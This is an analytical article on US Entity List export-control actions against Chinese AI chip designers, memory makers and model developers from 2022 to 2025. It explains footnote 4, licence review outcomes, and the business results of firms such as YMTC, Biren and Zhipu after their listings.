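# US Entity List actions against Chinese AI and chip firms, 2022–2025

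## How the Entity List works

The Entity List is a US government register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals. Anyone sending them goods, software or technology covered by US export law needs a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, publishes the list as a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules govern exports of commercial and "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses). BIS first published the list in February 1997 to name buyers who might divert goods to nuclear and other weapons programmes.

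In May 2019 BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and smartphone company, to the Entity List. It added Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers and servers, the next month. The number of Chinese parties on the list rose from 218 in 2018 to 787 at the end of 2023, according to BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). Additions between December 2022 and March 2025 included memory makers, AI chip designers, AI model developers and server makers.

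A seller must apply for a licence if a listed company is the buyer, the end user or an intermediary in the transaction. For most of the Chinese firms discussed here, this requirement covers every item under the EAR, including EAR99 items, a huge class of ordinary goods that are not on any control list and that sellers could normally ship to China without a licence. A listing also removes most of the exceptions that let exporters skip the licence. It doesn't freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from buying its products, as full Treasury Department sanctions would. People often call the list a blacklist, but BIS objects to the word and wrote in its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that the list is a tool for assessing transactions, which is correct in legal terms.

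### Getting on the list and getting off it

Under section 744.11 of the EAR, the government may list a foreign party if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS reissued that section in *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022).

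"Reasonable cause" requires far less than proof, and a risk of future conduct is enough. When BIS listed the Chinese chipmaker PXW Semiconductor in December 2022, it cited a risk that PXW would pass goods on to another listed party. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) gives no example of PXW having done so. Since October 2022, the risk can also come from circumstances outside the company's control, such as a home government that keeps blocking US officials from checking where exported goods ended up.

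The End-User Review Committee decides which parties are on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member agency can propose a party for listing, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. It can add a party by majority vote, but must vote unanimously to remove one or change its entry.

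Three of the four voting agencies can add a company to the list, but any one of them, such as the Defense Department, can block its removal in the committee. The committee also handles a separate register of trusted foreign buyers, called validated end-users. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to admit a buyer but only a majority to remove one, so the voting rules favour restriction in both cases.

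Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an agency that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. The higher bodies don't need to be unanimous, so a company can be removed over one department's objection, but only if another department is willing to pursue the appeal.

A company can do little to contest its listing. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal. To do so, a company sends the committee's chair a request with supporting evidence. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. The same agencies vote on the request under the same unanimity rule, and a company they turn down cannot use the EAR's appeals procedure.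 Companies also get no formal chance to object before they are listed, because Congress exempted these rules from the usual notice and public comment. The December 2022 listings took effect on December 16, three days before the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published them.

The committee lists parties by name, and a listing does not automatically cover the whole corporate group. Under the "legally distinct" standard, it covers a company's branches in the same country but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless BIS lists them too (Federal Register, 2025). This standard applied until September 2025, when the Affiliates Rule replaced it. It applies again while BIS suspends that rule, currently through January 10, 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

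### Which items are subject to the EAR

A listing applies only to items "subject to the EAR", meaning everything over which BIS claims jurisdiction. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out what that includes.

In the simplest cases, an item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because it is physically in the United States, whoever made it, or because it is of US origin, wherever it is now. An American-made server in Singapore is still subject to the EAR, so a Singaporean reseller needs a licence to send it to a company in China that is on the Entity List.

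Foreign-made goods are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if they contain enough controlled US content. The usual threshold for China is 25 percent of the item's value, compared with 10 percent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. A German machine worth $1 million is therefore subject to the EAR if it contains $300,000 of controlled US parts but normally not if it contains $200,000, though the threshold is zero for some sensitive items.

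Foreign direct product rules extend US law to items made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if the items contain no American parts. Each rule has its own list of technologies and its own list of destinations or customers.

Published technology and most published software are not subject to the EAR, and neither are the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A listed company can therefore still read published American research papers.

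### Footnote 4, step by step

Some entries on the list carry footnote 4, which applies a special foreign direct product rule to the listed party. BIS introduced the rule in October 2022, and it matters most for companies that design chips and pay other firms to make them.

Suppose a Chinese firm designs an AI chip and has it made by a foundry in Taiwan, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry uses some American etching and inspection tools to make the chip, but the finished chip has no American parts and has never been in the United States. If the Chinese firm is on the Entity List without footnote 4, the listing doesn't stop the foundry from delivering the chip, because the chip is not subject to the EAR on any of the simpler grounds.

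Now add footnote 4. The chip becomes subject to the EAR if it meets a product test and an end-user test.

A chip meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software (some chip-design programs count), or if it comes from a plant where a "major component" is the direct product of such US technology. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential tool built from the specified technology is enough for a foundry's chips to meet the test.

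The end-user test requires the foundry to have "knowledge" that the footnote 4 company is a party to the deal, or that the chip will go into something that company makes, buys or orders. In the example, the company ordered the chip, so there is little doubt that the test is met. It would still be met if the foundry shipped the chip to a packaging firm or server assembler instead, as long as the foundry knew where the chip was headed.

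Once the chip passes both tests, the foundry in Taiwan needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it can deliver. Foundries need this licence to send chips to these parties or to anyone acting on their behalf, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* (2023).

The United States can at least sometimes enforce this rule against a foreign company selling foreign goods. Since 2020, Huawei has been subject to footnote 1, an older rule with almost the same wording. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence, according to BIS's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). But the shipments ran from September 2020 to September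 2024, so the rule did not keep those goods from Huawei. And because the end-user test depends on what the supplier knows, a front company that hides the real customer can defeat it.

### How BIS reviews licence applications

Each entry on the list states how the government will review license applications. Most Chinese parties face a presumption of denial, which means officials expect to refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. A policy of denial is stricter, because officials refuse as a rule, whatever reasons the applicant gives. Some parties get case-by-case review, with no presumption for or against approval.

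The December 2022 rule applied both kinds of denial to one organisation. BIS had found that CETC 13, a Chinese state electronics institute, and one of its subordinate bodies were supplying Russia's military. It moved those two to a policy of denial for everything except basic food and medicine. The institute's other 11 subordinate bodies stayed under a presumption of denial.

Most entries carry a presumption of denial, but the government approved most licence applications involving listed Chinese parties from 2018 to 2023. According to published figures, it reviewed 3,934 applications and approved 2,641, or 67 percent. The approved licences were worth about $335 billion and the remaining applications $545 billion, so approvals covered only about 38 percent of the total value.

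Members of Congress have found these numbers alarming. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* covers January to March 2022 and criticizes BIS for denying only 8 percent of applications. That figure is accurate but omits the applications BIS returned. Tech Wire Asia's *The US is still approving export licenses for blacklisted firms from China* reports 192 approvals among the 242 applications decided in those months, and BIS returned another 31 "without action". The committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) explains that a return can mean that the applicant withdrew, the paperwork was incomplete or the item needed no licence. A return is therefore not quite a refusal, but it doesn't grant a new licence either. BIS's six-year figure of 33 percent "denied, revoked, or returned"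 combines all three outcomes, which makes the agency look tougher.

I would not read either number as the odds facing a supplier to a Chinese AI chip company.

Exporters can see each party's review policy in advance, and those who expect a refusal mostly don't apply. Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, also account for much of the volume, and the government reviews many of their applications case by case under policies it set in 2019 and 2020. Some of the approved Huawei items were exercise equipment and office furniture. The dollar values are also uncertain, since they are exporters' estimates of what they might sell over about four years, and BIS says many licences go partly unused.

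BIS did not report footnote 4 companies separately in its 2024 summary, so those figures don't show the approval rate for the firms most relevant here. An August 2025 law now requires a yearly report to two congressional committees that names the applicant, recipient, item and outcome for listed parties in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The first report was due in August 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer: Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025).

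### What a listing adds to the October 2022 controls

On October 7, 2022, BIS imposed controls on China as a whole. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. It also applied US law to more foreign-made products for 28 Chinese parties already on the Entity List. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended them to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to Chinese companies.

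Countrywide export controls on China depend mainly on the item, so a sufficiently powerful AI chip needs a licence whether the buyer is a military institute or a video game studio. The Entity List restricts exports to named buyers and covers ordinary items that the countrywide controls do not. BIS describes the list as a backstop for this reason.

For a foundry in Taiwan, a customer's footnote 4 listing matters mainly for less powerful chips. The countrywide controls have their own foreign direct product rule, so the foundry already needs a licence to send a top-end AI chip to China. If a chip falls below the performance thresholds, the foundry can generally make and deliver it to an unlisted Chinese company without a licence, but it needs one if the customer is a footnote 4 company.

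Washington can also relax the countrywide controls through licences while leaving every Entity List listing in place. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million requested. That total covers the whole country and does not separate out companies on the Entity List.

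BIS has called countrywide controls "more durable and effective" than relying only on company-specific restrictions and case-by-case reviews, but it kept adding companies to the Entity List. In December 2022, in its first large use of the list after that October, BIS added the memory maker YMTC without a footnote 4 designation and the AI chip designer Cambricon with one.

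## YMTC, Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads, 2022–2023

The rule that took effect on December 16, 2022 added 36 companies and institutes to the Entity List. *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the reasons. The bureau listed 30, including the AI chip designer Cambricon, for supporting China's military modernisation. It listed four others for the risk that they would pass goods to parties already on the list. One of those four was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory (the chips that store data in phones and solid-state drives). Of the remaining two, one had allegedly taken part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and the other had helped to export American electronics illegally to Iran for drones.

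### The December 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary and the smaller firm Hefei Core Storage Electronic posed a risk of diverting items to parties on the Entity List, including Huawei and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. It did not accuse YMTC of diverting anything. Its press release referred to items that these companies produce, so BIS seems to have worried that YMTC's own memory chips would end up in Huawei and Hikvision products, rather than that YMTC would resell American machines. YMTC was already on BIS's Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose reliability US officials have not been able to confirm. BIS moved it to the Entity List but said that blocked inspections were not the reason.

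BIS made a more serious but less specific allegation against the AI chip designers. One paragraph of the rule covers 21 organisations, ten of which have Cambricon in the name because the legally distinct standard required BIS to list each subsidiary separately. BIS said that all 21 had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernisation, and that all "are, or have close ties to" government organisations that support the military and the defence industry. The state connection is obvious for some of the other 11, which include a research institute of the state electronics group CETC and the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Cambricon is a publicly traded company, and BIS did not specify its alleged ties or name anything it had bought for the military.

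Both YMTC and Cambricon face a licence requirement for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Cambricon, unlike YMTC, was also among the 21 entities given a footnote 4 designation.

The difference in listings matters because YMTC and Cambricon need different things from abroad. YMTC designs, manufactures and packages its own chips, so it needs machines, spare parts and materials. An ordinary listing already hurts YMTC a lot because it covers American chipmaking tools and their spare parts. Cambricon owns no chip factory and depends on foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan. Under footnote 4, those foundries need a licence even for Cambricon's less powerful chips.

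Under the rule, a Japanese or Dutch toolmaker could still supply YMTC without a US licence if the machine was not otherwise subject to the EAR and the toolmaker's own government allowed the sale. BIS also used the rule to list Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese toolmaker and possible YMTC supplier, which made it harder for that company to buy American parts.

### YMTC: growth despite the listing

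YMTC stacks memory cells in layers, and more layers mean more storage on each chip. It began mass-producing 128-layer chips in 2021 and 232-layer chips in 2022, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026). The October 2022 controls restricted equipment for Chinese plants that make flash memory with 128 layers or more, so YMTC lost free access to American tools for its best products ten weeks before BIS listed it. The listing extended the restrictions to everything else subject to the EAR, including ordinary spare parts and equipment for older production lines.

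Caixin reports that the controls and the listing disrupted YMTC's expansion, but not how much each contributed. Their effects are hard to separate because the two measures came close together and covered many of the same machines.

YMTC did resume its expansion. By August 2026 its first two production phases in Wuhan were running at their full capacity of about 160,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that factories cut into chips). A third phase, due to start production by the end of 2026, should add another 100,000. The state-owned newspaper China Daily cites the broker Guosheng Securities, which expects two more plants after that, which would double YMTC's total capacity.

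YMTC's market share also grew. China Daily, citing the company's filing, puts it at roughly 13 percent of the global flash market in the third quarter of 2025. The research firm Counterpoint estimated its share of shipments at 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, third in the world behind Samsung and SK Hynix. Its position by revenue is less clear. Caixin ranks it lower by revenue because it sells mostly to consumer product makers and less to data centres, which pay more. But the Reuters reporter Baptista noted that YMTC's parent company, CCSH, claimed third place by both sales and shipments for the first quarter of 2026.

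CCSH, which gets more than 90 percent of its revenue from YMTC, more than doubled its revenue in 2024 and increased it by another 40 percent in 2025, to 63.2 billion yuan. Its profit was 14.2 billion yuan in 2025 and more than twice that in the first quarter of 2026. Caixin reports a first-quarter profit of 33.4 billion yuan, while KrASIA's *YMTC parent seeks USD 4.9 billion Shanghai IPO on AI memory boom* (2026) reports 36.7 billion.

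These profits are weak evidence about the listing, because 2026 has been an exceptionally good year for memory makers in general. AI data centres have bought so much memory that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have already sold much of their 2026 output. CXMT, a Chinese maker of working memory (DRAM) that BIS named in neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule, increased its first-quarter revenue by 719 percent to 50.8 billion yuan, according to the Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026). Scarcity mostly explains YMTC's gross margin on flash memory, which TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026) puts at 78.73 percent for the same quarter.

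Shipment share is a better measure because high prices do not inflate it. By shipments, YMTC became one of the world's three largest suppliers while on the Entity List, though it might have done so sooner without the restrictions. CCSH still warns investors about export controls and supply-chain disruption. It plans to spend 20.8 billion of the 33 billion yuan it is raising on upgrading its production lines.

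### The October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Entity List Additions* (2023) added 13 more Chinese companies to the list on October 17, 2023, all with footnote 4 and a presumption of denial for license applications. Eight belong to Biren and three to Moore Threads. Both firms design graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training. BIS did not tie the other two companies, Light Cloud (Hangzhou) Technology and Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing), to either group.

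BIS gave a broader reason this time. It wrote that the 13 companies develop advanced computing chips, which can provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. It did not identify any military customers or sales to them. Unlike in Cambricon's case, it also did not allege that the companies had acquired American goods for the military.

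On this reasoning BIS could list any Chinese company that designs a powerful enough AI chip. It did not do so. MetaX and Enflame, two rival GPU designers, do not appear in the rule, which makes them useful for comparison. (BIS listed another chip designer, Sophgo, in 2025.)

The rule also took effect almost immediately. Goods already aboard a carrier on their way to a port on October 17 could continue without a licence until November 16, but chips still on a foundry's production line had no grace period.

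### Biren changes its suppliers

Biren, founded in 2019, drew attention in 2022 with the BR100, a chip it claimed could match Nvidia's H100. A chip that powerful came under the October 2022 controls, so TSMC would have needed a licence to make it a year before Biren was added to the Entity List in 2023. The listing then removed the option of having TSMC make weaker chips. The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO* is therefore only partly right to attribute Biren's loss of TSMC to the listing. The chips Biren reported selling up to mid-2025 were two other models, the BR106 and BR110.

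In December 2025, before selling shares in Hong Kong, Biren told investors that its companies on the Entity List had stopped buying certain items from their earlier suppliers, including some essential to its GPUs. It had replaced these items with Chinese products or its own designs. Biren said that being on the list had caused no material harm and that no investor or customer had left because of it.

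In 2022 and 2023, Biren's largest supplier was a chip-design company it had used since 2020, which accounted for about 20 percent of its spending. In 2024 that supplier dropped out of the top five, and a contract manufacturer Biren had first used that year accounted for 32 percent. By the first half of 2025, none of Biren's five largest suppliers had worked with it for more than about 18 months.

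Replacing most of a supply chain in that time is expensive, so "no material harm" seems to understate the harm. Biren's research spending fell from 1,018 million yuan in 2022 to 827 million in 2024, though part of that may be because it had finished developing its first chips. In 2023 it also took a special charge of 108.7 million yuan on certain assets, about 6 percent of its total loss of 1,744 million yuan that year. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, links the charge to the listing and describes it as a loss for that year.

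A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 also generally bars Americans from investing in Entity List companies that design advanced chips. Americans can still buy publicly traded shares if they get no special rights over the company, but Biren's lawyers advised that they could not take part in its initial public offering. Biren still raised HK$5.58 billion (about $717 million) without them, and small investors applied for about 2,348 times the shares set aside for them, according to The Star's *China AI chip firm Biren raises US$717mil in Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

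Biren's sales came later, with 590 BR106 chips sold in 2023 and 9,344 in 2024. Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows revenue rising from 62 million yuan in 2023 to 1,035 million in 2025, with an operating loss of 1,042 million that year. Its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) reports a far larger net loss for 2025, 16.5 billion yuan. Most of the gap is a poor measure of business performance because it comes from the accounting treatment of early investors' right to sell back their shares, which lapsed when Biren went public in January 2026.

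In the first half of 2026, Biren's revenue reached 1,236 million yuan, more than in all of 2025, and its loss shrank to 377 million yuan. Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) also reports that the company had secured "ample capacity" across its supply chain. Biren has been paying early to get that capacity, and its prepayments for inventories and services more than tripled in six months, to 1,534 million yuan.

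### Moore Threads and Cambricon

Moore Threads lost TSMC as a source of high-performance chips when BIS listed it, according to Caixin (2025). FT Chinese's *Moore Threads taps China IPO investors as it faces challenges, opportunities* reports that the company acknowledged US restrictions had forced it to find domestic substitutes but did not reveal which foundry it uses now.

Moore Threads kept releasing products after the listing. In December 2023, two months later, it launched a cluster of 1,000 GPU cards, and by the end of 2024 it had one of 10,000. The first cluster is weak evidence of how the listing affected the company's chip supply, because making and packaging chips takes months and many of those cards probably contained chips from before the listing. The second is better evidence that the company had found another source of chips or had built up a large stock.

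Moore Threads lost 1,703 million yuan in 2023 and 1,618 million in 2024, according to TrendForce, and expected to become profitable in 2027 at the earliest. It is now ahead of that schedule. Bamboo Works, a news site that covers Chinese companies, reported that Moore Threads lost only 11.56 million yuan in the first half of 2026.

Cambricon has been subject to footnote 4 the longest of the three designers and has done the best. *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double* (Zheng, 2026) reports that the company's revenue and net profit both more than doubled in the first half of 2026. That year Cambricon also became the first company on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market to exceed 1 trillion yuan (about $148 billion) in market value. By August 10 its shares had fallen almost a third from their peak, so that value partly reflects investors' enthusiasm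 for Chinese AI chips in general.

### Did the listings build up domestic rivals?

Critics of export controls argue that the controls created the competitors they were supposed to hold back. Good evidence supports part of this claim. Jon Peddie Research, which studies the graphics chip market, describes how bans on Nvidia's best chips opened a market for Chinese products. Moore Threads calls US sanctions a risk but says they also speed up the switch to domestic chips.

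The countrywide export controls kept Nvidia's chips out of China. Biren's Entity List listing restricts what Biren can buy but does not keep out its foreign competitors, so it is not why Chinese customers buy from Biren.

The listed designers have not pulled away from rivals that BIS left alone, as they should have if the listings themselves had caused the boom. MetaX, one such rival, raised its revenue by 121.3 percent in 2025 as Chinese firms looked for alternatives to American technology, according to Caixin's *Chinese GPU Maker MetaX Doubles Revenue Amid Push for Domestic Chips* (2026). The table compares MetaX with the two firms listed in the October 2023 rule. The 2025 figure for Moore Threads is the company's forecast, from Caixin's *Moore Threads Projects 2025 Revenue to More Than Triple* (2026), and its 2026 growth rate comes from the Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore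 Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

| Revenue, million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren (listed October 2023) | 0.5 | 62 | 337 | 1,035 | 1,236 in first half |
| Moore Threads (listed October 2023) | 46 | 124 | 438 | 1,450–1,520 | first half up 147% |
| MetaX (not in the 2022 or 2023 rule) | – | – | about 720 | 1,600 | 562 in first quarter |

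All three grew fast, and MetaX sold the most in 2025. Enflame's revenue grew by more than 1,400 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Demand for Chinese AI chips explains this growth better than any of BIS's actions against particular companies.

Some of that demand comes from the Chinese state. Biren has worked with China's three big state-owned telecoms operators, and its customers include what it calls national-level AI computing platforms. In September 2024 it delivered a 1,024-GPU cluster in Nanjing for a telecoms customer under a contract worth 180 million yuan. Its total revenue that year was 337 million yuan.

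A narrower version of the critics' argument is stronger. By cutting designers off from TSMC, the listings may have pushed them to build Chinese supply chains sooner. Biren told investors that domestic suppliers lower its costs and give it better support, but it was selling shares at the time and had an incentive to say so. MetaX, which was in neither rule, also reports progress towards a self-sufficient supply chain with its newest chip, the C600. Even without a listing, the countrywide controls push any company with a powerful enough design towards Chinese suppliers.

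Defenders of the listings reply that the firms can now find customers but still struggle to get enough chips made. Chinese designers compete for limited advanced capacity at SMIC, the country's leading foundry, and US controls on chipmaking equipment slow SMIC's expansion. The designers are also still small. By an estimate Biren gave investors, Nvidia took 76.2 percent of China's AI chip revenue in 2024 and Huawei 18.2 percent, while no other company had more than 1 percent. Biren expected a share of about 0.2 percent for 2025.

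The reply is persuasive about manufacturing in general, but it doesn't show how much of the shortage comes from the listings. According to Jon Peddie Research, MetaX still relies on imported technology for several key components. Footnote 4 has largely closed that option to Biren and Moore Threads. This should give MetaX an advantage, yet its 2025 revenue was only slightly above Moore Threads' forecast. Three young companies with different products are too few to settle the question. Losing TSMC has probably also become more damaging since 2023. Biren had few customers then and could hardly have sold many more chips, but in 2026 it is paying months ahead to secure production.

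## Sophgo, Zhipu AI and the Inspur subsidiaries, 2025

In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 27 companies to the Entity List. One rule covered 16 companies, the chip designer Sophgo and related firms. Another covered ten companies belonging to Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM family of language models, and one firm working on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. In March the Trump administration added six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur.

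All three cases involved gaps in the controls. Huawei had obtained chips from a foundry that was not allowed to supply it. Zhipu could rent access to chips that it could not import, and Inspur's subsidiaries stayed off the Entity List for two years after BIS listed their parent.

### Sophgo and the chip in Huawei's processor

Sophgo designs AI chips and has ties to Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then one of Huawei's main AI processors, and found a chip made by TSMC. Huawei had been subject to a company-specific foreign direct product rule since 2020, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. TSMC alerted the US Commerce Department. According to press reports in late October 2024, the chip matched one that Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo.

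Sophgo replied that it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and that it had given TSMC a report showing it was not involved. A matching design is strong evidence of who ordered the chip, but it does not show how the chip reached Huawei or who at Sophgo knew.

BIS listed Sophgo and 15 other companies in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published on January 16. The rule does not mention TSMC. It says that the companies "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", but not that they diverted anything. BIS also repeated its reason for listing Biren and Moore Threads, that advanced chips further China's weapons and surveillance, and added that the 16 companies supply Chinese public security bodies. All 16 received a footnote 4 designation and a presumption of denial for license applications.

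Two of the 16, a Sophgo company and PowerAir, are in Singapore. TSMC had reportedly dropped PowerAir as a customer shortly before the listing.

TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo, so the listing probably changed little between them. But it meant that TSMC could not resume supplies without a licence, and that Samsung and every other foreign foundry also needed one to supply Sophgo.

The affair led the Commerce Department to order TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to its other Chinese customers. In April 2025 press reports put TSMC's possible penalty at $1 billion or more, since US law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions.

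BIS also changed its rules for foundries, which had depended heavily on what a foundry knew about its customer. In the same week as the Sophgo listing, it issued a rule requiring foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips, unless the designer is approved or the foundry can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption in November 2026. The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the foundry, which seems a better answer to the Sophgo problem than listing companies after the chips have shipped.

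### Zhipu AI: a listing without footnote 4

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, was founded in 2019 and grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) says that Zhipu's ten companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The rule names no military customer, contract or product, and does not accuse Zhipu of acquiring American goods for the military. BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) adds no evidence, but quotes Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, describing the additions as a message that supporting China's military modernisation has consequences.

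Zhipu faces a presumption of denial for all items subject to the EAR, but it did not receive a footnote 4 designation. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *Zhipu AI*, which reprints the company's reply, wrongly reported that it did.

Because BIS left footnote 4 off Zhipu's listing, foreign foundries could generally still sell Zhipu less powerful AI chips without a licence. BIS may have thought the footnote would add little, since Zhipu develops models and does not depend on foundries as Sophgo does. But two months later BIS applied it to Inspur's server companies, which also mostly buy chips.

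### Did the listing hurt Zhipu?

Zhipu responded on January 15, before the rule was formally published. It said the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it had its own core technology for large models. In *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), MLex expected the listing to damage business confidence and Zhipu's work with foreign partners.

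Zhipu repeated its claim to investors before selling shares in Hong Kong, saying this time that it had not relied on any item subject to the EAR between 2022 and mid-2025. Its directors also assumed that the United States would not expand the restrictions.

Zhipu and Tsinghua researchers trained GLM-130B, an early model in the family, in mid-2022 on 96 Nvidia servers containing 768 A100 chips, so "not relied" can hardly mean that no American chips were involved. The claim could be accurate if other companies owned the machines, because a customer who rents computing time does not receive the chips. But Zhipu bought some computing hardware of its own in those years, which is harder to reconcile with the claim unless all of it was outside the EAR.

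The company has since moved some of its work to Chinese chips. In January 2026 it said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei processors. That shows Zhipu can train a model on Chinese hardware, but GLM-Image is far smaller than the company's main language models. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reports that Zhipu is also using more Chinese chips for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Its inference cost per token (a word or piece of a word) fell by about 80 percent in the first half of 2026.

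Its sales give no sign of serious damage.

| Zhipu, million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57 | 125 | 312 | 191 | 954 |
| Research spending | 84 | 529 | 2,195 | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Net loss | 144 | 788 | 2,958 | 2,358 | 2,072 |

Most of the growth in 2026 came from selling access to models over the internet, which brought in 825 million yuan in the first half, up from 29 million a year earlier. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) puts annualised revenue in August at $1.6 billion, more than five times the first-half pace.

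MLex's forecast about foreign business has not held up so far. Sales in Malaysia and Singapore of models installed on customers' own computers were small but grew in the first months after the listing, from about 1 million yuan in all of 2024 to 18 million in the first half of 2025.

The Entity List designation did not deter investors for long either. Zhipu had raised more than 8.36 billion yuan privately before its initial public offering in January 2026, which raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Conventus Law. *Knowledge Atlas Eyes Shanghai's Nasdaq-Style STAR Market After Recent Hong Kong Listing* (2026), which uses Zhipu's legal name, reports that the company announced plans in June to raise up to 15 billion yuan more in Shanghai. In July it sold another HK$31.4 billion of shares in Hong Kong at HK$1,588 each. By September 1 the price was HK$1,230, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI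 Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026), a paper loss of more than a fifth for those who had paid the July price.

Revenue and share sales are better measures of demand for Zhipu's models than of its access to chips. Zhipu roughly doubled its average price for model access in 2026 while its costs per token were falling, which could reflect strong demand or a shortage of computing power. The company spends more than twice its revenue on research, much of it on computing, and has warned investors that it depends on outside providers for computing power. Being on the Entity List could slow its model training without affecting sales for some time. Still, "no material effect" looks closer to the truth than the predictions of serious harm.

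### Renting chips instead of importing them

The Entity List restricts sending items to listed companies. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. If a data centre in Malaysia trains a model for Zhipu, Zhipu sends data and receives the trained model, while the chips stay in Malaysia and the Malaysian operator remains their user. Before November 2026, Zhipu's listing did not by itself require a licence for this.

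Guidance from BIS (2026), dated May 31, states that exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even at a site in another country. Zhipu therefore could not equip its own data centre in Singapore with Nvidia's best chips unless the exporter had a licence, but it could rent time on the same chips from an independent operator there. It is unclear how much Zhipu rented abroad.

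The US government had started to close this gap earlier in the year. A chip licensing policy published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires buyers in China to screen remote users and exclude prohibited parties, including companies on the Entity List. A Chinese cloud company with chips approved under that policy should therefore turn Zhipu away. On January 12, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS direct authority over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill then went to a Senate committee.

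The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 goes further, but it controls the chips rather than treating renting as an export. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of such companies. BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule.

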